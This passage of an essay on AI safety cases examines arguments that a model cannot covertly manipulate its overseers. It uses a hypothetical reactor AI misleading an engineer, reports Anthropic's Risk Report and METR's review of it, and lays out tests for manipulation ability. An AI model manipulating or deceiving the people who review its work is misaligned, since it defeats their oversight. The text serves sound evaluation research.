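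A safety case of this kind also goes out of date. Situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a product more useful, so the developer is working to increase the same abilities whose absence makes the system safe. Barrett and colleagues recommend stating in advance which observations would invalidate the argument. For the reactor AI, one such observation could be that it starts to predict the engineer's decisions better than a copy with no access to those decisions.

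### When limited ability is the main safeguard

Anthropic uses a similar argument as part of a broader case. The first of eight main claims about misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Other claims cover how likely the models are to have harmful aims and how well monitoring and other safeguards would limit any damage. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

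METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

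That judgement gives some support to inability arguments, since a real assessment relied mainly on limited ability. This reliance also makes the assessment fragile, because each more capable model weakens the argument. Jurkovic and colleagues used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions.

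### Before calling the ability absent

The claim that the reactor AI cannot manipulate the engineer is too vague to test. A tester can instead measure whether the AI raises approval of flawed designs by more than two percentage points over a neutral description, provided somebody has planted known flaws in the designs. The designs should be ones that nobody will build, since it would be unethical to risk putting a flawed design into a real plant.

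The tests have to cover the whole system, with the memory, tools and message lengths it will have at the plant. The reviewers should be working engineers with a normal workload, and there should be enough of them to include some who are easily misled. At least some trials should last for months, because a system with memory may learn to predict an engineer only after hundreds of reports. No published study of manipulation or persuasion comes close to meeting these conditions.

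The tester also needs to know that the test can detect manipulation. One way to check is to run it on a model deliberately trained to win approval for wrong answers. If that model passes too, a pass for the reactor AI is very little evidence that it lacks the ability to manipulate.

Next, the tester should find out how easily the AI could acquire the skill. Developers could briefly train an isolated copy of the reactor AI to get designs approved. If the copy soon learns to mislead engineers, the original may need only a few training runs or a few months of stored notes to gain the same ability. This test matters particularly after unlearning, which brief retraining often reverses.

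Evidence that the system was trying is the hardest to get. Behaviour alone can't provide it, so a tester would need to examine the model's internal activity and training record. Researchers do not yet know how to read either reliably enough to settle the question. Until they do, an inability argument is most convincing for systems that are weak in general or have had little opportunity to learn about people. These can include a program that only simulates heat flow, but not a large language model with a chat window.

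If the reactor AI passed every test, the tester could say that this version, with these tools and this channel, did not measurably mislead this group of engineers. The finding would no longer apply once the developer retrained the model or gave it a longer memory, and the tester would have to run the tests again.
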